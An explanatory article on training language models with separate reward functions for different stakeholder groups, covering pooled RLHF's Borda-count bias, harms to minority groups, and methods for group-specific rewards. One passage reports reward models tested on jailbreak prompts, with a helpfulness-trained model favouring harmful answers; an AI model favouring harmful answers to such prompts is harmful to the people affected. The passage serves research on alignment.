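# Keeping stakeholders' reward functions separate in AI training

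## From one reward function to several

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, mainly the language models behind chatbots, on people's judgments of the systems' outputs. People compare answers, a scoring function learns from the comparisons to predict which answers people prefer, and the language model then learns to write answers that score well. RLHF usually combines everyone's judgments into one scoring function. Some newer methods keep a separate one for each group of stakeholders, meaning the people who build on a model, use it, or are affected by it. The groups' scores stay separate until someone balances them by a stated rule, or until a user or operator chooses a balance when using the model.

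### Training on human judgments

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the textbook account, which has three steps. InstructGPT, a family of OpenAI models, is a well-documented early case. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the models were built and includes numbers that give a sense of scale.

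A pretrained language model only continues text, so developers first train it to imitate good answers that contractors have written to sample prompts. InstructGPT used about 13,000 prompts, some of which the contractors also wrote. The resulting model is the starting point for all later training. It also serves as the fixed reference model, from which later training may not move too far.

Next comes the reward. For some 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine candidate responses. A ranking breaks down into comparisons, each a single judgment that one response is better than another; nine ranked responses yield 36 of them. The developers then fit a reward model, a language model with its output layer replaced so that it returns one number, r(x, y), for a response y to a prompt x. To get from numbers to choices they assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of preferring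 one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

When two responses have equal rewards, judges are equally likely to pick either. If one response's reward is higher by 1, judges pick it about 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 3, about 95%. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the observed comparisons as probable as possible, by minimizing the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the data.

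Because only differences enter the formula, adding 10 to every reward changes no prediction. The zero point is arbitrary, and Ouyang and colleagues shifted it so that the contractors' demonstrations had an average reward of zero. This is harmless with one reward function but becomes a problem with several, because somebody has to decide how many of one group's points equal one of another's.

The last step trains the policy, which is the language model seen as a rule that gives each possible response a probability. Writing π for the policy and π₀ for the reference model, the developers look for the π that maximizes

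E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

E[r(x, y)] is the average reward of the policy's responses. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from π₀. It is the average of the logarithm of π(y)/π₀(y) over the policy's own responses, and it is zero when the two models are identical. The penalty is needed because a reward model only approximates what people want, and a policy trained to maximize the reward alone drifts towards text that scores well but that people don't like. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

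*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives an exact solution to this objective, in which π(y) is proportional to π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β). Suppose the reference model finds two responses equally likely and one has a reward higher by 1. When choosing between the two, the trained policy gives the higher-reward response about 73% of the time at β = 1, while at β = 0.1 the odds in its favor are roughly 22,000 to 1. A small difference in reward can therefore almost entirely determine which response users see, so it matters a good deal whose judgments produced that difference.

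The preferences used to train InstructGPT came from about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, who agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Each comparison was usually judged by just one contractor because of cost. Ouyang and colleagues did not claim that their contractors, their customers or they themselves were the right source of preferences. They thought it impossible to align one system with everyone's preferences at once, and suggested models that developers could condition on the preferences of particular groups.

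Training has since become more complex. In the September 2026 edition of the textbook, Lambert describes preference training as one of three kinds of post-training, alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Separate rewards for different groups apply to preference training, where a program can't check the answer. The companies that make the most complex models have not published their full training methods, so outsiders know much less about how they handle disagreement among judges than about how OpenAI handled it in 2022.

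### One reward for each group

Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, start from a small change in the data: every comparison carries a label for the group whose preference it records. (They call a group a "party".) A group may be one person, or a set of stakeholders for whom many annotators supply judgments. The Bradley-Terry formula then applies once per group, with a reward function Rₘ for group m:

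P(group m prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ(Rₘ(x, y₁) − Rₘ(x, y₂))

A policy's value to group m, Vₘ(π), is the average of Rₘ over incoming prompts and the policy's responses. The value vector, V(π) = (V₁(π), V₂(π), …), lists these averages, one per group.

With one reward function, each policy's value is a single number, so any two policies can be compared. With several, the value is a vector, and Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014) explain in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* that vectors have only a partial order. If one policy does better for group 1 and worse for group 2, the values alone don't determine which policy is better. Pareto optimality is a weaker test, which a policy passes when no other policy gives some group more without giving another group less. The Pareto front is the set of all policies that pass.

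Zhong and colleagues give a small example that will recur throughout. It has three possible responses, A, B and C, and two groups of equal size.

| Response | Reward to group 1 | Reward to group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| C | 0 | 1 |

The letters could stand for anything. For example, A might argue one side of a contested political question, C might argue the other, and B might lay out both.

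On a graph with group 1's reward on the horizontal axis and group 2's on the vertical, A lies at the far right of the horizontal axis, C at the top of the vertical axis, and B halfway along the straight line between them. Moving along that line takes from one group exactly what it gives the other, so all three responses are Pareto-optimal. A fourth response, D, worth 0.4 to group 1 and 0.3 to group 2, would lie below and to the left of B. The Pareto test rules out D because B is better for both groups, but it doesn't determine which of A, B and C to choose. That choice requires a welfare function, a formula that turns the value vector into a single number to maximize.

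A language model samples its answers according to the probabilities in its policy, so in this example it could give A half the time and C half the time. The value vector of that policy is (1/2, 1/2), the same as B's. The groups might not consider the two equivalent, because B gives each group a middling answer every time, while the mixture gives each its favourite half the time and its least favourite the other half. The value vector doesn't show this difference because it contains only averages. Zhong and colleagues avoid the issue in their reward-based analysis by allowing only deterministic policies, which give one fixed response to each prompt.

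The same complication bears on a well-known objection to weighted averages. Suppose B were worth only 0.4 to each group. B is still Pareto-optimal among the three responses, because neither A nor C is better for both groups. But no weighted average will rank B first, because with weights w and 1 − w, A scores w and C scores 1 − w, and one of those is always at least 0.5. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) makes this point for any solution in a concave part of the Pareto front. I would be careful about applying the objection to language models.

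Flipping a coin between A and C gives each group 1/2 on average, which is more than either gets from the weakened B. The objection still fully applies when a group cares about each single answer rather than the average.

### An older idea

Rewards with several components come from multi-objective reinforcement learning, a field that predates chatbots. A typical problem is managing the water reservoir described in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021). Farmers downstream want water stored for the irrigation season, people on the shore want the lake kept low enough not to flood, and the power plant has its own needs. Engineers commonly assign a number to each outcome, train the system, look at the result and adjust the numbers until the behaviour seems acceptable. Hayes and colleagues object that this leaves engineers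 guessing at trade-offs that someone else, such as a government, should decide.

The opposing view is the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis", that any goal can be expressed as maximizing a single number. Roijers and colleagues reply that converting goals to one number is sometimes impractical even where it is possible in principle. They give the example of a committee whose members want different things and will find it easier to choose among actual policies than to agree on weights beforehand.

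In *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) apply the framework to language models by giving each stakeholder one component of the reward. But most multi-objective algorithms are efficient only for a small number of objectives, and most work considers two to four, whereas a public chatbot has far more stakeholders. The older work on collective policies also tends to assume the rewards are known, while RLHF has to estimate them from comparisons.

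### Groups and attributes

A component of the reward can also represent a quality of the response, such as helpfulness or harmlessness. This is called an attribute reward, and the mathematics is the same. If we relabel the axes of the A-B-C graph with these two qualities, A becomes a helpful but risky answer, B a cautious partial answer, and C a safe refusal.

The choice means something different when the reward functions belong to different groups of people. The InstructGPT team made a design decision about one product when it put helpfulness first in training, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. But a designer who picks A over C on a graph of two groups gives group 2 its worst outcome. The people in that group can object to their share, and may misstate their preferences to get a larger one.

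In practice, the distinction between attribute rewards and stakeholder rewards is less clear. Irrigation deficit and flood risk look like attributes, but farmers bear one and shore residents the other. Similarly, a chatbot that refuses more medical questions may harm some users much more than others, with no group reward to measure the difference. In a 2024 overview, Vamplew and colleagues propose combining the two kinds of reward by weighting the attribute rewards separately for each stakeholder, then applying a rule that balances the stakeholders. They knew of no existing agent of this type.

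An experiment that balances helpfulness against harmlessness can show that an algorithm finds good trade-offs, but not how two groups of people would fare under them.

### Where the groups come together

A collective policy, which serves every group in the same way, has to merge the groups' preferences somewhere. A group-conditioned policy, which may answer differently depending on the user's groups, can delay much of the merging. Merging can happen in five places.

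- In the data. Developers pile all comparisons together and fit one pooled reward. This is ordinary RLHF, and the fitting procedure settles the balance between groups without anybody having stated it.
- In the reward. Developers fit one reward function per group, combine the scores of each response (half of R₁ plus half of R₂, say), and train on the result as usual.
- In the training objective. The rewards stay separate during training, and a welfare function applies to the value vector of the whole policy.
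- In the model weights. Developers train one copy of the model per reward and average the copies' parameters. Ramé and colleagues did this with a copy for each objective. Lambert mentions Cohere's Command A as a commercial model that merges specialists, though there the specialists cover different tasks, not different groups.
- At response time. Developers keep several policies, or one adjustable policy, and the choice waits until somebody asks a question. One agent in the multi-objective literature watches its user's reaction, apologizes if the user seems displeased, and switches to another policy.

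Merging in the reward and merging in the objective are equivalent for weighted averages, but they can differ for other rules. One such rule is to maximize what the worse-off group gets. If this rule is applied to each response, the coin flip between A and C is worth 0, because the worse-off group gets 0 from either response. If it is applied to the whole policy, the coin flip is worth 1/2, as much as B, because each group averages 1/2. A developer who wants the compromise answer B rather than alternation between A and C should therefore care whether the minimum is taken for each response or over the whole policy.

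Waiting until response time keeps the most options open, but it does not remove the conflict. Ouyang and colleagues observe that a model conditioned on a group may still affect people outside that group, and that somebody still has to decide which groups to condition on.

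## What a single pooled reward hides

The A-B-C example has only three responses and two groups, so readers can work out by hand how a pooled reward balances the groups.

### The A-B-C example without group labels

For group 1, A's reward is 1/2 higher than B's, so under the Bradley-Terry model its members pick A over B about 62% of the time. For group 2 the difference is reversed, and its members pick A about 38% of the time. Because the groups are equally large, A wins exactly half of the pooled comparisons. The pooled comparisons also split evenly between A and C (73% of group 1 and 27% of group 2 pick A) and between B and C (62% and 38% pick B).

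The only pooled reward that fits these results gives all three responses the same score. Training on it leaves the policy at the reference model, because only the KL penalty has any effect. A real sample would rarely split exactly in half, and Zhong and colleagues point out that chance variation, or an arbitrary tie-breaking rule, may then select A or C and leave one group with a reward of 0. If the developers keep the labels and learn two rewards, the Nash rule, which maximizes the geometric mean of the groups' values, and the egalitarian rule, which maximizes the minimum, both pick B from the three responses.

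A population in which everyone is indifferent among A, B and C would produce the same pooled comparisons. Any choice would be fine for that population, but here A is the worst outcome for half the people. Without labels, developers can't tell which population they are serving.

In this example, the average of the two groups' rewards is also 1/2 for every response, so even a utilitarian who knew both reward functions perfectly would be indifferent. Pooling does, however, prevent developers from applying a different rule that favours B.

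Now suppose group 1 supplies 60% of the comparisons. A wins 52% of its comparisons with B and 55% of those with C, and the fitted reward puts A about 0.19 above C. At β = 0.1, if A and C are equally likely under the reference model, the trained policy produces A between six and seven times as often as C. Averaging the group rewards would have a similar effect, since it puts A 0.2 above C. The pooled and average rewards stay close as long as no group has strong preferences.

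### Pooling as a voting rule

When some people care much more than others, a pooled reward can rank responses differently from how their average value to people would rank them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, analyse this as a case of "hidden context", meaning anything that affects people's judgments but isn't given to the reward model, such as who is judging. They prove that a pooled reward ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the average probability that a response wins against the alternatives. The name comes from an election method in which a candidate gets a point for every rival a voter ranks lower.

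The reason lies in where the fitting stops. For each response a, it stops when

average over b of σ(r(a) − r(b)) = average over b of the share of comparisons that a wins against b

The right-hand side is a's Borda count. The left-hand side rises with a's reward, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher reward.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example of how pooling can fail. Everyone gives response 1 a reward of 0.5. Ninety percent of people slightly prefer response 2 and give it 1, while the other 10% find it offensive and give it −10. The average reward is 0.5 for response 1 and −0.1 for response 2, so the utilitarian choice is response 1. But response 2 wins 56% of the pooled comparisons, so the pooled reward ranks it first.

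A comparison records which response a person prefers, but not how strongly. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people with stronger preferences choose more consistently, but this effect soon levels off. At a reward difference of 5, people already choose the higher-reward response in 99.3% of comparisons, so increasing the difference to 10.5 changes almost nothing.

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a more concrete case, a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most users would rather not read about Pell Grants, an aid program for low-income students, so training on the pooled reward makes the chatbot mention the grants less. This spares the majority a small inconvenience, but low-income students lose information they need to work out how to afford college. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences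 could be quite dangerous, and they don't conclude that strong preferences should always count in full.

Pooling can also favour a compromise that the average rejects. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, three equally large groups judge summaries.

| Summary | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

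The medium summary has the lowest average, but the pooled reward ranks it first because it wins 50.3% of the pooled comparisons against each of the others. Shirali and colleagues consider this a defect and call it "mediocrity promotion". An egalitarian who took the numbers at face value would also choose the medium summary, since it is the only one that leaves no group with 0. But the developers would have made that choice by a margin of 0.3 percentage points, without having chosen an egalitarian rule.

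The Borda result assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly from all the responses, and a reward model that can give any response any score. Restricting the reward model can make matters worse. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a theorem by Ge and colleagues showing that, when rewards are a weighted sum of fixed features, a Bradley-Terry fit can rank one response above another that every judge prefers. Neural reward models are far more flexible, so this is a limiting case. The way developers collect labels also matters. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that RLHF follows the majority on each pair if only one person judges each comparison.

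Developers could also choose a different voting rule. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) presents fitting procedures that approximate two other rules, Copeland's and Kemeny's, and shows which fairness conditions each satisfies.

### Why better fitting can't recover the average

A better algorithm would not solve the problem, because populations with different average rewards can produce the same comparisons. In the example with the offensive response, judges choose response 2 in 56% of comparisons. A population in which everybody prefers response 2 by a reward difference of 0.24 would also choose it 56% of the time. Response 1 has the higher average reward in the example, but response 2 has the higher average in this second population. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the order of the average rewards from anonymous comparisons when judges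 choose without error. Shirali and colleagues prove a similar result for any continuous preference model, including Bradley-Terry.

Shirali and colleagues also give an approximation for how far the pooled comparisons stray. If d is the average difference between two responses' rewards across people, and Var is the variance of that difference, then

share of people choosing the first response ≈ σ(d) + ½ · σ″(d) · Var

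The second derivative σ″ is negative when d is positive, so disagreement moves the share towards 50%. A pooled fit leaves out the variance term, which makes a contested preference look like a weak one. Because some pairs are more contested than others, the error varies between pairs and can change the ranking of the responses.

The pooled reward's ranking can also depend on which responses the developers compare. Shirali and colleagues construct a case with two equal groups and three responses, in which the third has the lowest average reward. Raising the third response's share of the sampled alternatives from 2% to 4% reverses the pooled ranking of the other two, and collecting more data doesn't correct this.

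To see how often this could happen with real opinions, they took 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys and estimated a reward for each answer from the choices of Republicans, Democrats and everyone else. Varying which answers were compared could change the Borda ranking for 306 questions, about 20%, and the top answer for 136. On a question about considering an electric vehicle, "not at all likely" had the highest average reward, but the next, milder answer had the highest Borda count. The estimated rewards depend on an assumed model of how people choose.

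Pooling also had a moderate effect in an experiment with language models. Shirali and colleagues relabelled a public set of chatbot dialogues as if three groups had judged them, one preferring long exchanges, one short and one medium. A reward model trained on the pooled labels agreed with the average of the three groups' rewards on 89.6% of test pairs, compared with 93.9% for one trained only on labels that all three groups shared. Pooling therefore lowered agreement by about four percentage points, even though the experimenters had designed the groups to conflict. Policies trained directly on the comparisons, with no separate reward model, scored lower, at 67.4% with pooled labels and 71.7% with shared labels.

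They use the average as their standard because moving the arbitrary zero point of one group's reward never changes which response has the highest average, though it may change which has the highest minimum. They accept that a policymaker might still want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

Recovering the average requires some information about who judged what. Knowing that the same person made two comparisons is enough to estimate the variance term and partly correct for it. If every group labels every pair, developers can directly train a policy that converges on the right answer. But Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three groups, any such method has to discard every pair on which the groups disagree. As a practical solution, they suggest learning a separate reward for each group, averaging the rewards and relabeling the data with the result, though this requires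 training and storing more models.

### How much a group can lose

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) derive a lower bound on how much pooling harms a particular group. The bound depends on the group's share of the feedback, η, and on its distinctiveness, ε. With two groups, ε is the distance between their choice probabilities. For example, if one group picks one response over another 80% of the time and the other group does so 30% of the time, the distance on that pair is 0.5. With more groups, ε is how much farther this group is from some reference group than the next most distant group is.

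The argument runs as follows.

- A pooled fit reproduces a mixture of the groups' choice probabilities, with each group weighted by its share.
- This mixture lies at least ε(1 − η) away from the group's own probabilities. A group that supplies a tenth of the data makes up a tenth of the mixture, and the rest of the population determines the other nine tenths.
- Choice probabilities can only change so fast as rewards change, so the pooled reward must differ from the group's own reward by at least a proportional amount.
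- A policy trained on the wrong reward is worth less to the group than one trained on the group's own reward.

Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that the group's loss is at least a constant times ε(1 − η), where the constant depends on β and on the reward model's features. The loss grows with the square of the difference in rewards, but the last step of the proof mistakenly leaves ε(1 − η) unsquared. Because this quantity is less than 1, squaring makes it smaller, so the proof as printed supports only the weaker, squared bound. The proof also assumes that a single Bradley-Terry model can fit the mixture exactly, which Shirali and colleagues show is not always possible. The qualitative conclusion that small and distinctive groups have the most to lose probably still holds.

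A more important limitation is that Chakraborty and colleagues measure a group's loss against the policy that would be ideal for that group alone. In the A-B-C example, ignoring the KL penalty, group 1's ideal policy always answers A and is worth 1 to that group. A policy that always answers B is worth 1/2 to each group, so both groups show a loss of 1/2, even though an egalitarian would pick this policy. Unless the groups share an ideal policy, every collective policy leaves some group with such a loss, including the one that Chakraborty and colleagues train with separate rewards by maximizing what the worst-off group gets.

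Much of the impossibility in their theorem comes from having a single policy, though they call it an impossibility result for RLHF with a single reward. The theorem is still a reason not to pool rewards, because it ties a group's loss to its share of the data, which may have nothing to do with how much weight anyone thinks the group deserves. It doesn't prove that separate rewards would close the gap. Showing that requires comparing two collective policies, as in the A-B-C example, where choosing B instead of A raises the worse-off group's reward from 0 to 1/2.

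### Testing a pooled reward model

Chakraborty and colleagues also measured how well a pooled reward model predicts each group's choices. GPT-4 simulated both groups of annotators, one instructed to prefer responses that an elementary school student could easily understand and the other to prefer responses that only a PhD student in the field could understand. The researchers varied the ratio of the two groups in the training data.

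| Majority to minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 | 0.686 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 | 0.608 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 | 0.588 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 | 0.568 |

From the first row to the last, the reward model's accuracy falls 28 percentage points for the minority and rises 5 for the majority. Most of the minority's drop occurs by the 2:1 ratio, where the model predicts the minority's choices slightly worse than a coin flip would. Accuracy for the majority does not improve beyond that ratio.

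The overall figures are simple averages of the two groups' accuracies, so the minority counts for half regardless of its share of the training data. A developer would more likely test on data with the same mix as the training data. The weighted average for the last row, at 10 to 1, is 0.689, slightly above the first row's 0.686. That test would give the developer no sign that the reward model had stopped working for the minority.

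Giving GPT-4 two different instructions produces two groups that are internally uniform and have opposite preferences. Real groups overlap, and their members disagree with each other, so the effect may not be the same size for them.

### Evidence from human raters

No published study appears to have repeated the ratio test with human groups. *PEBS* (2026), which covers part of the question, trains a pooled reward model on PRISM, a public dataset of preferences from people in 75 countries. It reports 64% accuracy on 278 people whose judgments were not used in training. That figure is an average over all of them, so the model's accuracy for a minority could be well below it.

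*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) reports prediction accuracy by group, though for political choices rather than chatbot responses. All the language models it compared predicted the preferences of college-educated participants better than those of other participants. A group's share of the data is only one possible cause of such a difference.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested pooling on human comparisons in which the hidden context was the instruction given to raters. In half of the dataset, raters chose the more helpful and honest response, and in the other half they chose the less harmful one. The researchers then tested the reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers. The model trained on the helpfulness half scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52.4% of these prompts, compared with 3.7% for the model trained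 on the harmlessness half. The pooled model did so for 25.1%, a balance between helpfulness and safety that nobody had chosen. The two halves reward different attributes of a response rather than the preferences of different groups, so the test doesn't measure how much pooling harms a group of people.

### When pooling does little harm

If all groups have the same reward function, the variance term is zero and pooling loses nothing. Some real groups may come close. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 raters, mostly from the United States and the United Kingdom, chose between two courses of action in everyday scenarios. Raters of different nationalities, ages and genders favoured actions showing a particular trait at similar rates, though they could still have disagreed about individual scenarios. Other groups differ enough for pooling to matter. *Operationalizing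 Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025) collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, and models trained on different groups' preferences behaved differently.

Pooling is also fairly safe when disagreement is mostly noise. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the pooled reward ranks responses in the same order as the average reward if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. Random slips of attention might meet this condition, but it fails when most people find a response harmless and a few find it offensive, because opinions about that response vary more than opinions about a bland one.

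In practice, noise seems to account for the smaller part of the disagreement. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) sorted disagreements in human-labelled datasets by cause and traced most of them to factors such as underspecified prompts and differing tastes in response style. These factors can divide people within a demographic group as easily as people in different groups, so labels for nationality or age would not capture them.

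Developers can look for hidden context even without labels. Siththaranjan and colleagues fit a reward model that returns a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single score, then calculate how much of the variation in scores the responses themselves explain. In one version of the method, the figure was 0.89 for the helpfulness comparisons and 0.77 for the harmlessness comparisons, but 0.53 for the two combined. A low figure suggests that one reward combines several, but developers can't tell from it whose they are.

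## Learning a reward function for each group

When every comparison has a group label, developers can fit a separate reward model to each group's comparisons. This avoids averaging across groups, but each group has to supply enough comparisons to train a whole reward model, and a small group may not have enough. If the comparisons are unlabeled, developers first have to work out which people to group together.

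### Sharing features between groups

Zhong and colleagues reduce the cost by having the groups share most of the reward model. Just before its final layer, a language model represents a prompt and response as a list of d numbers, or features, written φ(x, y). The method keeps these features fixed and treats each group's reward as a weighted sum of them:

Rₘ(x, y) = θₘ · φ(x, y) + C

θₘ contains group m's d weights. The constant C is the same for every group and cancels out of every comparison.

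Fitting each θₘ separately would mean estimating d numbers per group. To avoid this, Zhong and colleagues assume that the groups' rewards vary along only a few directions:

θₘ = U αₘ

All groups share the matrix U, which has d rows and r columns, with r much smaller than d. Its columns are directions in the space of features, and they span a low-dimensional subspace. The r coefficients in αₘ are the weights that group m puts on each direction. If r is 3, the directions might roughly correspond to brevity, formality and caution, though the fitting procedure doesn't produce these labels. One group could then have a large positive coefficient for brevity and another a negative one.

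Developers fit U and all the coefficient vectors together, choosing the values that make everyone's comparisons most probable. Comparisons from every group help locate the directions, while each group's own comparisons determine its coefficients. Unlike pooling, this lets groups share the directions that describe their preferences and still want opposite things.

The method also puts a confidence set around each group's estimate, containing every weight vector within some radius of it. Distance is the root-mean-square difference between the reward gaps that two vectors predict on the pairs the group judged. If a group has judged very few medical answers, its confidence set will include weight vectors that assign very different rewards to medical answers. Policy training can then be cautious by valuing each candidate policy at the least favourable rewards in the sets.

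### The error bound in numbers

Zhong and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the distance between the estimated and true weights is, for every group, at most a constant times

√[ (r² + d · r² · log(d) / M + log(M/δ)) / n ]

M is the number of groups, and n is the number of comparisons per group, or the smallest such number if the groups supply different numbers. The first term comes from estimating a group's own coefficients, the second from estimating U, which the M groups share, and the third from requiring the guarantee to cover all the groups at once.

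The corresponding bound for a group fitted alone is proportional to √(d/n). Sharing improves on it only if d · r² · log(d) / M is smaller than d, which means M must exceed about r² · log(d).

For d = 4,096, a common width for language models with several billion parameters, and r = 5, the threshold is about 208 groups. With five groups, the second term is about 170,000, more than forty times d, so the bound is worse than the one for separate fitting. With 1,000 groups, the second term falls to about 850, and the whole bound is slightly less than half the bound for separate fitting.

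These figures are only a rough guide because the theorem leaves out constant factors. Sharing looks better if we count free parameters. Separate fitting has d · M parameters and shared fitting has r(d + M − r), which is smaller whenever M exceeds r. With 20 groups in the example above, sharing cuts the number of parameters to about a quarter. But two groups gain nothing from sharing two directions, since any two weight vectors already lie in a two-dimensional subspace. By either measure, this method is unlikely to help much when there are only two or three stakeholder groups.

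Zhong and colleagues' simulation falls between the two measures. It had 24 groups, 24 features and three shared directions. The threshold was therefore about 29 groups, so the theorem did not guarantee an improvement. Joint fitting was still clearly better. With 150 comparisons from each of the smaller groups, its average error was 0.399, compared with 0.622 for separate fitting. With 3,000 comparisons, the errors were 0.119 and 0.225.

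The design favoured sharing, however. The 24 groups formed three clusters of eight, and the weights in each cluster were within about 5% of a common value, so each group had seven similar groups supplying data about the same direction. The true rewards also fitted the three-direction assumption exactly. Real groups may differ in ways that a few shared directions don't capture, and the bound doesn't cover the resulting error.

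The theorem assumes that the groups' coefficients together cover all r directions and that the compared responses vary in all d features. A more restrictive assumption is that n is much larger than d. With 4,096 features, even the smallest group would need many more than 4,096 comparisons, which excludes many of the groups that most need to borrow data from others.

The radius of the confidence sets depends on a constant that the theorem doesn't specify, so Zhong and colleagues tried several values. With the constant at 2.4, the sets contained all 24 true reward functions at once in 99.15% of simulated runs, above the 95% target. They could check this because they had generated the rewards themselves, whereas developers working with real people have no true reward function to check against.

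### Finding groups from people's choices

Chakraborty and colleagues address the case without group labels. Their method still requires a record of which comparisons came from the same person, but no other information about that person. It uses expectation-maximization, a standard technique for fitting a model when some relevant information is missing. Developers choose the number of groups, provide a starting reward model for each, and then repeat two steps.

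1. Assign each person to a group. Each reward model gives a probability for every choice the person made. Multiplying these probabilities shows how well that model explains the person's choices as a whole, and the person joins the group whose model has the highest product.
2. Refit each reward model to the comparisons of the people now assigned to it.

Suppose 30 people prefer simple answers and 30 prefer expert ones, and the first assignment puts 18 of the first kind and 12 of the second under reward model 1, with the rest under model 2. After refitting, model 1 leans slightly towards simple answers and model 2 towards expert ones. Most of the 12 people under model 1 who prefer expert answers now fit model 2 better, so they move to it, and the next refit makes the two models more distinct. The process stops when the assignments stop changing. As with expectation-maximization in general,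 a bad first assignment can lead to a poor final division.

How well this works depends on how many comparisons each person makes. In the A-B-C example, sorting people by a single comparison of A with C would put 27% of them in the wrong group, even if developers knew both reward functions exactly, because members pick the response their group likes less 27% of the time. Nine equally informative comparisons would reduce this error to about 7%. A few contractors who each judge thousands of pairs are therefore much easier to sort than many users who each judge only one.

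Chakraborty and colleagues tested the algorithm again on users simulated by GPT-4, with 40 in each of two groups. They trained on 30 users from each group and kept the other 10 for testing. After the fourth iteration, the algorithm had put all 60 training users in the right group, and it did similarly well on three datasets with different pairs of preferences.

This was an easy test because the researchers told the algorithm that there were two groups, and each simulated user followed one of two instructions. With real users, developers would have to choose the number of groups. They couldn't choose it by how well the model fits the training data, because adding groups almost always improves that fit. They could check whether an extra group helps to predict choices left out of training, but the researchers didn't try this. The two groups were also the same size, so the result doesn't show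 whether the algorithm would find a minority that supplied a tenth of the data, the case in which the pooled reward model did worst.

The algorithm also assigns each person wholly to one group, although people can belong to several groups at once, and somebody might want simple answers about medicine but expert answers about programming. It finds the groups that best explain people's choices. If people differ most in how long they like their answers, it will separate them by that, even if the developers wanted to know how patients and doctors differ. Zhong and colleagues require labels partly for this reason, since their welfare function balances the interests of the groups.

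### The cost of being a small group

Estimation error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of comparisons. If developers fit a separate reward function for each group, and one group supplies a tenth as many comparisons as another, the error in its reward function will be about three times as large. Halving that error would take four times as many comparisons.

A pooled reward's error for a distinctive group doesn't disappear as data accumulates. For a very small group, though, the noise in its own reward may be larger than that error, so the pooled reward may predict the group's choices better until the group has supplied enough comparisons. In the simulation by Zhong and colleagues, policies based on separately fitted rewards kept improving with more data, while those based on a pooled reward stayed well short of the best policy, even when the pooled data was reweighted so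 that every group counted equally.

Borrowing data from other groups helps only up to a point. Zhong and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, any method's policy falls short of the best one by at least a constant times √(r/n), a bound that does not include the number of groups. Even if other groups' data identified the shared directions perfectly, a group would still have to supply comparisons to show its own position along them.

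### Choosing whose judgments to collect next

Human judgments are expensive, so developers often have AI models guess what people would prefer. These guesses are better for some people than for others. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) studies how to spend a limited budget of human judgments in this situation. Its model reads personas, which are written profiles of individual people, instead of learning a reward function for each group. But the question of whose judgments to buy next is the same for groups.

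A small language model first predicts every persona's choice between two responses to each prompt. Each persona's score is 1 minus the average squared error of these predictions, and buying the true label for a comparison removes its error. The method has to estimate these errors before seeing any labels, so it asks three other, more capable models for their predictions too. If the small model gives a probability p that the persona prefers the first response, and the other models' average is q, the expected squared error is

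q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

This comes to 0.46 when p is 0.8 and q is 0.3, but only 0.16 when both are 0.8, so the first comparison is a better use of the budget.

The method then multiplies the expected improvement by two priorities. One is a fixed weight, which developers can raise for a target group that is especially important to their application. The other is higher for personas with low current scores. In the main setting, a label for a persona scoring 0.77 counts about 1.6 times as much as an equally informative label for one scoring 0.87. The method collects the label with the highest product, updates that persona's score and repeats. Ding and colleagues prove that collecting labels one at a time this way exactly maximizes their estimated welfare function.

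They tested the method mainly on collections of synthetic personas from different regions, with a budget to label 20% of the comparisons. A randomly chosen 10% of personas served as the target group. The scores below are percentages for the African collection.

| How the labels were chosen | All personas | Lowest-scoring 10% | Target group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No true labels | 81.87 | 77.05 | 80.96 |
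| At random | 85.53 | 81.81 | 84.87 |
| New method, no special priorities | 90.38 | 87.53 | 90.39 |
| New method, both priorities | 90.24 | 87.11 | 94.43 |

Choosing labels well gave everyone a better score than choosing at random. Adding the priorities raised the target group's score by another four points, but lowered the average score by 0.14 points and the score of the lowest-scoring tenth by 0.42. The lowest-scoring tenth's score fell because the target group was random, so most of the worst-served personas were outside it.

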